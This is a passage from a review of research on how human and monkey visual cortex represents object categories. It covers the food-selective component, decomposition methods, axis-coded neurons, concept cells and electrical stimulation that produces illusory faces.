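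Paul Downing and Nancy Kanwisher looked for a food response in 1999 and found none. Khosla and colleagues suggest that food-selective neurons share voxels with other neurons, which dilutes their signal. The food component's responses correlated at 0.53 with people's ratings of how prominent food was in each picture, compared with 0.41 for the average of the voxels that contributed most to the component. The face component was no more selective than its top voxels.

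Food in photographs tends to be warm in colour, curved and richly textured, so Khosla and colleagues tested whether these features could explain the response:

- After they statistically removed the effects of colour, curvature and texture, food ratings still correlated with the response at 0.58. The best measure of warm colour correlated at only 0.16 once they had removed the effect of food.
- Food in cool colours evoked a stronger response than other things in warm colours.
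- In pairs of pictures that produced similar activations in a late layer of AlexNet, the food picture evoked the stronger response in every participant.
- In a subset with equal numbers of pictures from nine categories, components for faces and food appeared again. No comparably selective component appeared for airplanes, clocks, giraffes or the other four, although pictures within each of those categories looked more alike than the food pictures did.

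The team also found the component in a second dataset. They then fitted an encoding model to it and ran the model on 1.2 million photographs. The 1,000 with the highest predicted responses all showed food, even when the photographs were greyscale.

Voxels that contributed strongly to the component still tended to respond to saturated colours in pictures without food, with a correlation of about 0.4 between the two maps. This may be because colour is unusually useful for recognising food. Khosla and colleagues quote a patient who had lost colour vision after brain damage and could recognise peas and bananas by size and shape, but thought an omelette looked like a piece of meat.

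Later experiments with new pictures confirmed part of this account and weakened another. Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), in the conference presentation *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*, located the component in six new people. It again responded more to food than to other things, and it responded very similarly to greyscale versions of the pictures, this time in measured data. It also responded more to food than to tabletops and other scenes within arm's reach, though by a smaller margin. But when the researchers showed the objects cut out on a white background, it no longer responded more to food. So the response must depend on the surroundings or on something else that ordinary photographs of food have in common.

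Cortinovis, Orlandi and colleagues (2025), in *Object dimensions underlying food selectivity in visual cortex*, another conference presentation, suggest what that might be. They found two food-selective clusters. Clutter, and to a lesser extent colour, affected responses in the inner cluster, which lies between face and scene regions. The outer cluster partly overlapped with regions that respond to tools and other objects people can handle. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* goes further and attributes food responses to the fact that people grasp food and bring it towards themselves. It also points out that three studies of food in the Natural Scenes Dataset reported no tool selectivity, although the pictures include scissors and kitchen utensils. One of those studies suggested this was because it examined the underside of the brain, whereas tool responses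 are often clearest on the outer side.

The component is well established, since it appeared in different people and datasets, but the name "food" is less certain. The name describes what the top pictures share, but the cut-out experiment is the best evidence so far that it is too broad. Colour alone is now an unlikely explanation, but clutter and graspability could still plausibly contribute, perhaps in different clusters.

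### Categories or continuous dimensions

Researchers disagree about what the food component and the other four components mean for the organisation of visual cortex. The categorical view holds that the basic units are regions devoted to particular categories, while the dimensional view holds that cortex contains continuous maps of graded properties and that these regions are where the maps peak. The gradients that Huth and colleagues found using film clips and the 66 object dimensions of Contier and colleagues support the dimensional view, but both teams chose the features before fitting them to brain activity.

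van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026), in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, tested the two views by decomposing the activity inside category-selective regions. If the categorical view were right, a few components tied to the preferred category should explain each region and stay within it. If the dimensional view were right, all the regions should share one set of components that cuts across categories.

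The researchers used data from the four participants who had completed every session of the Natural Scenes Dataset, and analysed the fusiform face area, the extrastriate body area and the parahippocampal place area separately. They chose the number of components that gave the smallest error when predicting a hidden block of the response table from the rest. They then ran the decomposition 100 times from random starting points, combined the reliable results, and kept components whose responses had an average correlation above 0.3 across all four people.

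Eight components remained in the face area, explaining 33% of the variance in its voxels' responses. The body area had 20 components, which explained 39%, and the place area had 10, which explained 29%. To name the components, 38 people described what each one's top 20 pictures had in common. CLIP then selected the descriptions that best fitted each component's responses to the whole image set.

The most consistent component in each region matched that region's preferred category. Others reflected finer distinctions, such as hands and arms in the body area, or open and enclosed spaces in the place area. Still others had little to do with the preferred category, such as components for food and text in the face area. The face area also had a component for animals, but Van Dyck and colleagues cannot tell whether it reflects animal faces or living things in general.

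These components might all be points on a single scale of face-likeness, with faces at the top, bodies lower down and text near the bottom. The raw responses give this some support, because the components' response profiles were very similar (cosine similarities above 0.64, where 1 means identical in shape). The similarities fell to around zero or slightly below after the researchers subtracted the average profile, but this is partly a result of the subtraction itself, which removes whatever the components have in common, including any shared scale of face-likeness. Better evidence against a single scale is that the components matched across people and that most of them formed separate clusters within each region.

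Another objection is that the extra components might come from voxels at a region's edge that barely prefer its category. If so, the most selective voxels should respond to fewer components, which would make their responses sparser. Selectivity and sparseness were almost uncorrelated in the body and place areas (−0.03 and −0.01). In the face area the correlation was 0.23, just short of significance with four participants, so strongly face-selective voxels may be somewhat more specialised.

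Components from the face area also predicted responses in body regions, and a face component from the body area reappeared in several face regions. One of these is in the frontal lobe, too far from the body area for blurring between neighbouring regions to explain the match.

Van Dyck and colleagues conclude that both views describe parts of one organisation, in which regions specialise in overlapping selections from maps that spread across visual cortex. Their results rule out the simplest categorical account, in which a face region carries information only about faces, but they are weaker evidence that the underlying code is continuous. NMF gives every picture a graded strength on every component, so it would produce graded values even if each neuron gave an all-or-nothing response to one category.

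The number of components also depends on the analysis. Khosla and colleagues decomposed the whole ventral pathway, required a correlation of 0.5 between people, and found five components, most with familiar category names. Van Dyck and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 and found up to 20 in a single region, so neither number is a count of the brain's categories. The two views' predictions differ most for borderline cases, such as a doll or a cat's face seen from behind the ear, which are rare in collections of ordinary photographs.

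### Beyond the ventral stream

Object categories describe brain activity even less completely outside the ventral stream. Marvi and colleagues compared the ventral stream with two other routes through visual cortex, the lateral stream on the outer side of the brain and the dorsal stream towards the top. Researchers associate the lateral stream with movement and social information, and the dorsal stream with visually guided action. The team decomposed each stream separately in four participants of the Natural Scenes Dataset, with 20 components and 50 runs per person. Online volunteers then rated how strongly each picture showed the property that seemed to activate a component most.

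| Stream | Components and their correlation with the ratings |
|---|---|
| Ventral | faces 0.80, bodies 0.70, scenes 0.63, food 0.60, text 0.44 |
| Lateral | implied motion 0.66, group interactions 0.45, hand actions 0.45, spaces within reach 0.31, scenes 0.30 |
| Dorsal | implied motion 0.43, scenes 0.39 |

Most of the lateral components concern what people are doing, so a list of object categories would miss them. The correlations are also lower there and in the dorsal stream, where some components had no clear interpretation. This may be because still photographs are a poor way to study areas that process movement.

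Deep networks trained on photographs predict all three streams about equally well, which is odd if the streams do such different things. Marvi and colleagues blame the usual scores. Encoding models and representational similarity analysis give much the same result if the features are rotated, meaning replaced by certain mixtures of themselves, so they largely ignore which features individual neurons prefer. Their alternative, sparse component alignment, compares how pictures group by component:

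1. Decompose the brain responses, and mark each pair of pictures 1 if the same component responds most strongly to both, and 0 otherwise.
2. Average these marks over all the runs.
3. Do the same for the network's activations, and correlate the two sets of averages.

For AlexNet trained on object recognition, the scores were:

| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding model | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
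| Representational similarity analysis | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Sparse component alignment | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Only the last measure sharply separates the ventral stream from the other streams. Marvi and colleagues infer that networks and the ventral stream share preferred features. But a score of 0.19 is compatible with many differences, and when the researchers matched components one to one between network and brain, they found only modest similarity in every stream.

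### Naming thousands of patterns

Inspecting top pictures by eye is practical for five components but not for thousands. *BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) automated this inspection for all eight participants of the Natural Scenes Dataset. It decomposed each brain region separately with four methods: principal components analysis, NMF, sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent components. For comparison, it also treated each voxel as a pattern.

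Each participant had seen only about 10,000 pictures, so the team used an encoding model to predict responses to some 120,000 more. The naming then proceeds as follows:

1. For each pattern, the system collects the 6 pictures with the highest strength among the measured responses and the 10 highest among the predicted ones.
2. One AI model writes a caption for each picture, and a language model proposes several concepts that the captions share, such as "open mouth".
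3. The team ran these steps on more than 10,000 promising patterns and merged near-duplicates, which produced a dictionary of about 1,300 concepts.
4. For every picture in the collection, CLIP shortlists 300 concepts from the dictionary. A model that can inspect images then decides whether each one applies, and checks every "yes" a second time.
5. The system scores each pattern against each concept.

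The score uses the 0.2% of pictures that activate the pattern most:

score = c × (top pictures that show the concept) / (all top pictures)

The factor c raises the score for rare concepts, up to a maximum of 2. The system computes the score separately for measured and predicted responses and averages the two. It uses half of the pictures to choose the best pattern for each concept and the other half to report the score. These are the average numbers of concepts, out of about 1,300, for which at least one pattern passed:

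| Method | Above 0.5, measured data only | Above 0.5, predicted data added | Above 0.8, predicted data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 | 15 |
| Principal components | 20 | 78 | 11 |
| NMF | 19 | 61 | 10 |
| ICA | 11 | 207 | 34 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 104 | 219 | 51 |
| Sparse autoencoders and ICA | 105 | 250 | 58 |

With predicted data, sparse autoencoders matched 219 concepts, while single voxels matched only 86. This supports the idea that voxels mix signals that a decomposition can separate. NMF did worse than single voxels, although it had revealed the food component. NMF may be better at finding a few dominant patterns than many fine ones.

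The advantage of sparse autoencoders over ICA is less clear. The autoencoders produced about 9,000 distinct patterns that passed the 0.5 threshold, compared with 226 for ICA, but they matched only slightly more concepts, which means that many of their patterns must match the same concepts. The penalty on active units helped only moderately. In one participant, the largest autoencoders matched 18.2% of concepts without the penalty and 25.0% with the strongest one, measured on the half of the pictures used for choosing patterns.

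A score of 0.5 is also fairly easy to reach. Because c can be 2, a rare concept can pass when little more than a quarter of the top pictures show it. In the measured data, the top 0.2% of half a participant's pictures is only about ten pictures. And because the final score is an average, strong support from predicted responses can make up for weak support from measured ones.

Wasserman and colleagues showed how much this matters by keeping the decompositions that had learned from both kinds of data but selecting the top pictures from measured responses alone. The share of concepts that passed fell from 21.5% to 9.8% for autoencoders and ICA combined, and from 6.7% to 3.8% for single voxels. Concepts from decomposition still passed more than twice as often as those from single voxels, but ICA now did better than the autoencoders, with 10.4% against 5.6% when each method used a single model.

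Many of the named patterns fit what researchers already knew. The body area had patterns for tennis, jumping, hands and brushing teeth, and the place area had separate ones for landscapes, commercial buildings and stone architecture. In the body area, the sets of concepts overlapped by 84% on average between two participants and by 61% across all eight, more than chance would predict. In the occipital face area and the word area, the overlap was not reliably above chance.

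The body area also had a pattern for surfing, but an apparent surfing region later failed Golbari and colleagues' specificity test, which checks a concept against close alternatives. BrainExplore names a pattern only from the pictures that activate it, without such a test, so a name like "surfing" is a hypothesis. Wasserman and colleagues acknowledge this and call for targeted experiments to confirm the new patterns.

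### Components borrowed from a network

When a decomposition uses only measured responses, its components can come only from brain activity, noise, the choice of pictures and the method's constraints. BrainExplore also uses predicted responses, which may contain patterns from the encoding model's image features, so it is harder to tell whether a component comes from the brain or the model. Other studies go further and learn all their components from a network before using any brain data.

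*Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) presents a system that divides a photograph into an 8-by-8 grid and takes a description of each square from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. The system compares each description with 1,000 learned patterns, called prototypes, keeps the 128 most similar, and rebuilds the description as a weighted mixture of them. During training, it uses the rebuilt squares to predict the next square and adjusts the prototypes to improve the prediction. Although the training used no labels, individual prototypes came to respond to subjects such as faces, zebras, airplanes or crowds. After this training, a linear model predicts each voxel's response from the prototypes.

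Across eight regions in eight people, this raised the mean correlation with measured responses from 0.338 for the original DINOv3 features to 0.394, about 70% of the noise ceiling. In the one participant tested, the four most heavily weighted prototypes alone gave about half of the full model's correlation. Making the features easier to interpret did not worsen prediction. The improvement does not establish that the brain uses these prototypes, since some of it may come from the extra layers that process the DINOv3 features first. The researchers say that the prototypes need not correspond to anything biological.

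They also used the prototypes to edit pictures. Setting the face prototypes to zero removed faces from the generated images, and strengthening them added eyes and mouths to objects. Strengthening them also raised the predicted response of face regions much more than strengthening random prototypes did. But a large increase is unsurprising, because the same encoding model had both selected the face prototypes and predicted the responses.

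Mao and colleagues also started from networks, training sparse autoencoders on the activations of several vision networks. They then paired each voxel with the autoencoder unit that responded most similarly to the same pictures. The best pair had a cosine similarity of 0.76, but the average voxel's best match was only about 0.24, even with thousands of candidate units.

Neither study can show whether cortex uses categories or dimensions, because any set of network components will yield weights or a best match for every voxel. The food component is stronger evidence about the brain, because nobody specified food in the analysis beforehand. But a component from functional MRI may reflect either a separate group of neurons or one of several preferences that the same neurons have. Only recordings from individual cells can distinguish these possibilities.

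## Recording from single neurons

A microelectrode next to a neuron picks up its individual spikes, so researchers can test whether a region that responds to faces, food and text has separate neurons for each, or neurons with mixed preferences. In inferior temporal (IT) cortex, much of the evidence favours an orderly kind of mixed preference called the axis code.

### Firing along one direction

Suppose two features describe every object: how animal-like it is and how compact its shape is. Under an axis code, a neuron's firing rate is a weighted sum of the features plus a baseline. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives the formula for face neurons, which written out is

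r = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₀

where the f's are the object's features, the c's are the neuron's weights and c₀ is its baseline. Take a neuron with weights (3, 0) and a baseline of 5 spikes a second. A cat at (2, 1) produces 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 5 = 11 spikes a second. A snake at (2, −3) is just as animal-like but far less compact, and it also produces 11. An object at (4, 1) produces 17. The weights define a direction in the space of features, called the neuron's preferred axis, and firing depends only on how far along that axis an object lies.

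This neuron's firing cannot separate the cat from the snake, but a second neuron with weights (0, 2) and a baseline of 8 fires at 10 for the cat and 2 for the snake. If there are at least as many neurons as features, and the neurons' axes point in different enough directions, a computer can calculate the features from the firing rates.

Encoding models use the same sum for voxels. The axis code adds the claim that a single neuron's firing rises steadily along one direction and stays flat along every direction perpendicular to it. The main alternative is the exemplar code, in which a neuron has a preferred object and fires less the further another object is from it. A neuron that preferred the cat at (2, 1) would fire less for the object at (4, 1), while the axis neuron fires more. Wadia's doctoral thesis, *How we imagine* (2024), recounts that exemplar models could not explain the caricature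 effect, in which exaggerating a face's distinctive features makes the face easier to recognise.

### Faces and objects in monkeys

In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) tested the axis code in macaque face patches, which correspond to human face regions. According to Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code*, they showed two monkeys 2,000 faces and recorded from 205 neurons. They described each face with about 50 numbers for the positions of landmarks, such as the eyes and mouth, and for the skin's texture and shading. Each neuron's firing was proportional to a face's position along a single axis, and the researchers could reconstruct a face from the neurons' combined activity.

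In the most telling test, the researchers designed faces that looked drastically different but should have had the same effect on a given neuron. The neuron responded identically to them, so it could not have been signalling a particular individual.

Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, rejected the claim that the paper had "cracked the code" for recognising individual faces. They wrote that researchers had long proposed that groups of neurons represent faces together, and that nobody had seriously argued for one neuron per face. Their account of the history is fair, but it doesn't refute the paper's new result, the steady rise in firing along one axis.

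Bao, She and colleagues (*A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, 2020) extended the idea from faces to objects in general. No single set of landmarks works for both a cat and a kettle, so they took the features from AlexNet. They ran 1,224 images of 51 objects, each seen from 24 angles, through the network and reduced the activations of a late layer to 50 dimensions, which kept 85% of the variance. The responses of individual IT neurons again varied along axes of this space.

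In 29 neurons, the axis model explained 49.1% of the variance in responses. Only 87.8% of the variance was repeatable from one set of trials to another, so the model captured about 56% of what any model could have explained. Allowing the response to curve along the axis barely improved the fit.

The first two of the 50 dimensions ran roughly from spiky to stubby shapes and from animate to inanimate things. Neurons whose axes pointed in similar directions on these two dimensions clustered together in the cortex, forming four networks, one each for faces, bodies, spiky objects and stubby objects. The same map appeared at three successive stages of IT cortex, and neurons at later stages responded more consistently to an object seen from different angles. On this account, a face patch is the part of a larger map where neurons' axes point towards animate, stubby things.

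Bao and colleagues also located the map with functional MRI using silhouettes and meaningless "fake objects". The fake objects in the face quarter of the space did not look like faces, yet they revealed the same layout. This is good evidence that the map depends more on visual shape than on meaning. The label "animate" is also uncertain, because with a different set of images the second dimension separated curved from straight-edged shapes instead.

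Bao and colleagues found no clustering beyond the first two dimensions, so neighbouring neurons could have quite different axes in the other 48. A voxel's signal averages over those differences and preserves the coarse preference, which may be one reason functional MRI shows face and body regions clearly but distinguishes poorly between mammals.

Something similar may happen earlier in the pathway, in area V4. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that the responses of many V4 neurons change gradually and almost linearly across images ranging from those that excite them least to those that excite them most.

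### An axis that changes within a tenth of a second

Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that the simplest form of the axis code, in which each neuron has one fixed axis for everything, fails for faces. They recorded from two face patches in three macaques, showing one animal 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, and calculated each neuron's axis twice, once from its responses to faces and once from its responses to objects. The two axes should have matched if each neuron had a single fixed axis, but neither explained any of the variance in responses to the other kind of picture.

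They then repeated the calculation in 20-millisecond steps. From about 50 to 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the face axis lined up with the object axis, and both pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie. The face axis then reversed direction, while the object axis stayed the same. In the first patch, 62% of neurons clearly reversed their preference on the two main dimensions, and many neurons also became sensitive to finer features, such as the distance between the eyes.

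Shi and colleagues interpret the early code as detecting a face and the late code as telling faces apart. Their decoding results support this. With enough neurons, faces reconstructed from the late responses were easier to identify than those from the early ones, and a decoder trained on one period failed completely on the other. Animal bodies with the heads greyed out sometimes excited the neurons more than faces did but left the axis unchanged, so a strong response alone did not cause the switch. Monkey faces triggered the switch reliably, while dog faces did so only sometimes.

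So the dispute between specialised modules and a general-purpose code may partly reflect timing. The same neurons seem to use the general code first and a face-specific one a few hundredths of a second later, and functional MRI is too slow to separate the two. This change over time is also hard to reconcile with standard networks such as AlexNet, in which each unit has one fixed response to a picture. When Shi and colleagues applied their analysis to AlexNet's units, the face and object axes agreed, as expected for units with a single axis.

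### Seeing and imagining in people

In *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects* (Science, April 2026), Varun Wadia and colleagues looked for the axis code in people. They recorded 714 neurons in the ventral temporal cortex of 16 patients with epilepsy. According to Wadia's thesis, the first 12 patients saw 500 greyscale objects on a plain background, four times each, for a quarter of a second at a time, and occasionally answered a question about the last picture.

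Of the 714 neurons, 456 responded selectively to the pictures, which showed faces, plants, text, animals and other objects. The axis code fitted 367 of these, or about 80%. In the thesis, which had fewer patients, it fitted 218 of 384 visually responsive neurons, or 57%. Most of that gap comes from how responsive neurons were defined. The axis code fitted about 51% of all recorded neurons in both, so "about half of the neurons" is a more reliable summary.

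In the thesis, the axis model explained more of the responses than the alternatives, including exemplar coding, as it does in monkeys. Wadia and colleagues used the model to reconstruct the objects patients were viewing and to generate artificial pictures designed to drive a neuron as strongly as possible. One neuron in the thesis responded to every category except faces, so the model did not reduce every neuron to a preference for one category.

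Six of the patients then closed their eyes and imagined objects they had seen earlier (Michigan Public, *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path*, 2026). Of the 107 axis-coded neurons recorded during this imagery task, 43 (about 40%) became active again, at roughly the same strength as during viewing. Their firing for an imagined object also varied with that object's position along the same axis. Some other neurons fired only during viewing, and some only during imagery.

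Earlier brain scans had shown that imagery activates visual cortex, but each voxel contains so many neurons that seeing and imagining could have used separate ones. In *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, Fleming and Dijkstra (2026) consider the main advance of the work to be its evidence that some of the same neurons are active in both. They add that the 40% overlap is probably a lower bound, since noisy recordings hide some of it, and that visual features explained the reactivation better than the objects' meanings did.

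The researchers also tried to identify which object a patient was imagining. According to the Simons Foundation, which helped fund the work, they used the neurons' axes to pick the closest match from the set of pictures, and the result was either correct or similar, such as a pot in place of a teacup. Choosing from a fixed set is easier than producing a picture from nothing, but a pot and a teacup share a basic shape, so the error suggests that the neurons carried visual detail. A decoder could also easily tell from the neurons whether an object was seen or imagined.

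When the patient's eyes are closed, the retina sends no image of a teacup, so the activity must draw on the patient's memory. That memory may not be stored in ventral temporal cortex, because the signal that reactivates these neurons could come from elsewhere. Caltech's *Imagine That* reports that finding the signal's source is one of the team's next aims.

### Concept cells

Neurons in the medial temporal lobe behave very differently. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described concept cells there, which fired in response to very different pictures of the same person or landmark, and in some cases to the written name (*Simple and complex cells revisited*). The best-known cell responded to photographs of the actor Jennifer Aniston. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) also reports responses to her spoken name.

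A written name looks nothing like a face, so no visual feature can explain why one cell responds to both. The responses also reflect personal experience. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a cell that responded to photographs and the written name of the actor Mr. T. It also responded to Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in the *Rocky* films. They take this to be a learned association, because a cell for the general category of *Rocky* characters should have responded to Stallone too. In another experiment, cells in this region that responded to one item quickly began to respond to a second after the patient learned to pair the two.

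Neighbouring cells usually respond to unrelated things, so functional MRI would show little difference between Aniston and anyone else.

Some selective cells do not meet the full definition. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* found 314 cells that responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, but only 86 of them (27%) also responded to the written name.

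A cell that responds to exactly one of the pictures shown may still respond to many other concepts. In 2008, Quian Quiroga and colleagues estimated that a typical cell responds to 50 to 150 concepts. The figure follows if a cell responds to about one thing in 200 and an adult can recognise between 10,000 and 30,000 things. If a researcher records from such a cell while showing 100 pictures of different things, there is a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) that it responds to none, a 30% chance that it responds to exactly one, and a 9% chance that it responds to two or more. About three-quarters of the cells that respond at all would therefore seem to respond to only one concept, even though each responds to around a hundred.

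Testing with few pictures exaggerates how narrow a cell's preference is, and it also hides most of the cells that have one. The sleep study notes that any of its unresponsive neurons might have been a concept cell for something the patient never saw in the experiment. Using few pictures does not undermine the finding that a cell responds to the same person across photographs and names, because that finding depends only on pictures and words the researchers did show.

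### From features to categories

Graded responses to many objects seem to give way to rare responses to a few somewhere between ventral temporal cortex and the hippocampus. One proposal is that cells in the medial temporal lobe respond to a small region of feature space. The two axis neurons from the earlier example illustrate this. Suppose a third cell receives signals from both and fires only when the first produces between 9 and 13 spikes a second and the second between 8 and 12. The cat produces 11 and 10, so the cell fires. The snake produces 11 and 2, and the object at (4, 1) produces 17 and 10, so the cell does not fire for either. If most cats lie close to (2, 1), the cell will appear selective for cats, although its inputs carry only information about features.

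Cao and colleagues tested this proposal with their 500 photographs of 50 kinds of object. They first needed a feature space that came from the brain. In the fusiform gyrus, between 41% and 44% of the responsive electrode contacts followed an axis code, though each contact records the combined activity of many neurons. In patients who saw a second set of photographs, models fitted to the first set predicted the responses of 35% of responsive contacts in the left fusiform gyrus and 50% in the right.

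Cao and colleagues also report that the axis model explained 63% of the variance in fusiform responses, while category labels explained only 17%. This comparison is less convincing because the 63% is an average over all responsive contacts, and fewer than half of those passed the test of axis coding on held-out pictures. The model was therefore probably fitting some noise.

They then combined the axes and reduced them to a two-dimensional map, with one dimension running from natural to artificial things and the other from animate to inanimate. Pictures of the same category fell close together. They placed the responses of 928 neurons from the amygdala and hippocampus on the map. For each neuron, they smoothed the firing rates across the map and looked for an area where firing was higher than in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. They found such an area for 106 neurons, or 11%. The area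 typically covered 20 to 30 pictures from 10 to 15 categories.

Each category had ten pictures, so these neurons responded to a minority of the pictures in each. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons respond to shared visual features and that category preferences are a by-product. An earlier study, *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, reached a similar conclusion from 3,173 neurons in the same two structures, using a feature space taken from a deep network.

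Arruda and Quian Quiroga are unconvinced by this kind of evidence. They criticise related work on faces for showing each picture only once, using a lenient criterion for what counts as a response, and finding response regions with odd, convoluted shapes. They also consider the neurons' response time, around 438 milliseconds, too late for visual processing and more typical of memory. Their main objection is that things that look alike are often related in meaning, so a cell that responds to meaning could produce a compact region on a visual map.

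The first and last of these points apply to Cao and colleagues too. They also showed each picture once, apart from occasional repeats, which they left out of the analysis. With single showings, noise alone could make a category-selective cell seem to respond to only some members of its category.

Some evidence supports the proposed wiring. Activity in the two regions rose and fell together, and electrode contacts with an axis code were more strongly linked to the medial temporal lobe. But region-coding neurons were not especially likely to fire in time with rhythms in visual cortex. Of the 35 tested, 34% did so with rhythms in the fusiform gyrus, compared with 46% of all 189 neurons recorded at the same time as visual cortex. For the neighbouring inferior temporal gyrus, the shares were 63% and 62%.

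Wang, Brunner and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features*, examined more directly whether neurons represent how pictures look or what they mean. They recorded 1,770 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus of 15 patients and used representational similarity analysis to compare each neuron's firing with the pictures' visual features and meanings. The visual features came from an object-recognition network, and the meanings came from a language model that had processed a caption of each picture.

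The results favored meaning, but only twelve neurons followed it in one set of pictures and five in the other. Wang and colleagues report these as 10.2% and 9.4%, which implies that they calculated the percentages from only about 118 and 53 of the 1,770 neurons. With a 5% threshold, about six and three of these would have passed by chance.

In their recordings from larger contacts in 20 patients, whether the medial temporal lobe looked visual or semantic depended partly on the analysis. By the same similarity test, a significant share of contacts there (11%) followed meaning, while the share that followed visual features was no higher than chance. When the researchers fitted a weighted sum of features instead, 18% of the contacts followed visual features and 13% followed meaning.

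Tuning to a region of visual feature space is a plausible first step towards representing a category. It can explain why a cell responds to many cats, or to cats and other small furry animals, but not why a cell responds to both a person's face and their written name, which are far apart in any visual feature space. Those responses require learned links between things that look different, and none of these experiments has shown where the links form.

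### Where the electrodes are

All the human neurons described here were recorded in patients with epilepsy, at sites their surgeons chose. Those sites are often in the medial temporal lobe, so researchers have recorded thousands of neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus and far fewer in visual cortex. In Wadia's thesis, all the ventral temporal neurons were recorded with 18 bundles of fine wires, each at a single spot.

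In monkeys, neurons with similar preferences on the two main dimensions sit together, so recordings from 18 spots could easily over-represent some kinds of object and miss others. The 80% figure therefore describes only the tissue around those wires. Recordings this sparse also cannot show whether human cortex has a map like the one Bao and colleagues found. They could trace that map because they chose where to record.

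Recordings are lacking in some important parts of the temporal lobe. Wang and colleagues had no electrode contacts in posterior temporal cortex, so they relied on functional MRI there. Arruda and Quian Quiroga note that single-neuron recordings from the anterior temporal lobe are scarce, although damage to it can make people lose knowledge of what things are. If visual features become concepts there, as signals travel to the hippocampus, researchers have recorded little of that process.

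Electrodes also detect some neurons more readily than others. They can miss cells whose spikes barely exceed the background noise, and cells that rarely fire. Missing the rarely firing cells makes a typical neuron look more active than it is. The patients' axis codes closely match those of healthy monkeys, so epilepsy is unlikely to have created the code, but there is no such check for concept cells that respond to names.

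Even at the sites they cover, these recordings do not settle the question about food, because Wadia and colleagues sorted their pictures into five categories, none of which was food. Their results show that mixed preferences are common in human ventral temporal cortex, but the food component could still come from a separate group of neurons that nobody has yet recorded.

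## Stimulating and losing parts of the cortex

A region's activity may reveal that a person is looking at a cat even if the brain doesn't use that activity, so researchers also disrupt regions and observe what changes. Suppose two regions both receive signals about cats from an earlier visual area, but only one passes them on to the areas that produce the word "cat". A decoder will detect the cat equally well from either region's activity, but the person will fail to name the cat only when researchers disrupt the region that passes the signals on.

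Researchers can stimulate the cortex, usually with electric current, or study people who have lost part of it to injury or disease. Stimulation is brief and reversible, so researchers can test the same person with and without it. Its effect on neurons is less clear, because current can both add activity and mask existing activity.

### Distorting a face

Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020), in *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, stimulated 52 sites in the fusiform gyrus of patients with epilepsy, having first recorded which sites preferred faces. At the bedside, each patient looked at a human face while the team delivered either real current or a sham with no current, and then said whether the face had changed. Sham current never distorted the face. Real current did so at nine sites:

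| | Rear of the fusiform gyrus | Middle of the fusiform gyrus |
|---|---|---|
| Face-selective sites | 6 of 17 | 0 of 7 |
| Other sites | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

The effect of stimulation depended more clearly on a site's position than on its preference for faces. Stimulation had an effect at 6 of 24 face-selective sites and 3 of 28 others. If it were equally effective at both kinds of site, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still arise by chance about one time in six. The three effective sites that were not face-selective all lay right beside face-selective ones, and Schrouff and colleagues think the current reached those neighbours. That is plausible, but the same argument could explain away almost any effect near a face region.

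Stimulating 18 of the 24 face-selective sites produced no change that the patient noticed. Normal perception may not depend on those sites, the current may have been too weak, or other face regions may have compensated for the disruption. Whatever the reason, a site's selectivity for faces in recordings is a poor predictor of whether stimulating it will change how a face looks to the patient.

One patient had more thorough testing. Current distorted how he saw his own face in the mirror and a cartoon face on paper, and he also saw a face during stimulation with his eyes closed. He said one eye "became someone else's". These effects occurred only with stimulation of one site in the rear part of the fusiform face area. Stimulating two face-selective sites about a centimetre away had no effect. Schrouff and colleagues call these bedside reports anecdotal because they had little clinical time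 and could not synchronise the current with a controlled sequence of pictures.

### Illusory faces on a box and a ball

Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, stimulated the fusiform face area of a 26-year-old man while he looked at objects other than faces. According to the transcript in Discover's *Facephenes*, he briefly saw two eyes and a mouth when he looked at a box. On a ball he saw them sideways, like "some sort of cartoon character". When a nearby site that responded more strongly to colour was stimulated, he saw rainbows. He reported no other change in the objects.

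This bears on the dispute over whether the brain represents categories in specialised modules or in a distributed code. Face regions carry some information about objects that aren't faces, and if the brain used that information, disturbing the region might have changed how the box looked. Schalk and colleagues conclude that some regions take part in only one mental process, and they warn against assuming that the brain uses any information that scientists can decode from its activity.

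They have strong evidence that current in this region can make a person see an illusory face, but their claim that it does nothing else rests on one man's descriptions of fleeting impressions. Those descriptions could easily miss a small loss in his ability to tell one box from another. Discover also points out that an earlier patient who received similar stimulation saw faces distort but did not report illusory ones.

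In monkeys, the effects of stimulation are less specific to one category. *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects* reports that stimulating macaque face patches strongly distorted the perception of faces and left that of many objects unchanged. But it also altered the perception of cartoon houses and of apples, whose shape is consistent with a face. The effect on apples fits the map of object space that Bao and colleagues found, in which a face patch is tuned to a range of shapes that includes faces. *It is not just the category* reports that stimulating a patch that responds most to bodies affected how monkeys categorised inanimate objects as well as bodies, and that the effect varied with the position of the choice targets on the screen.

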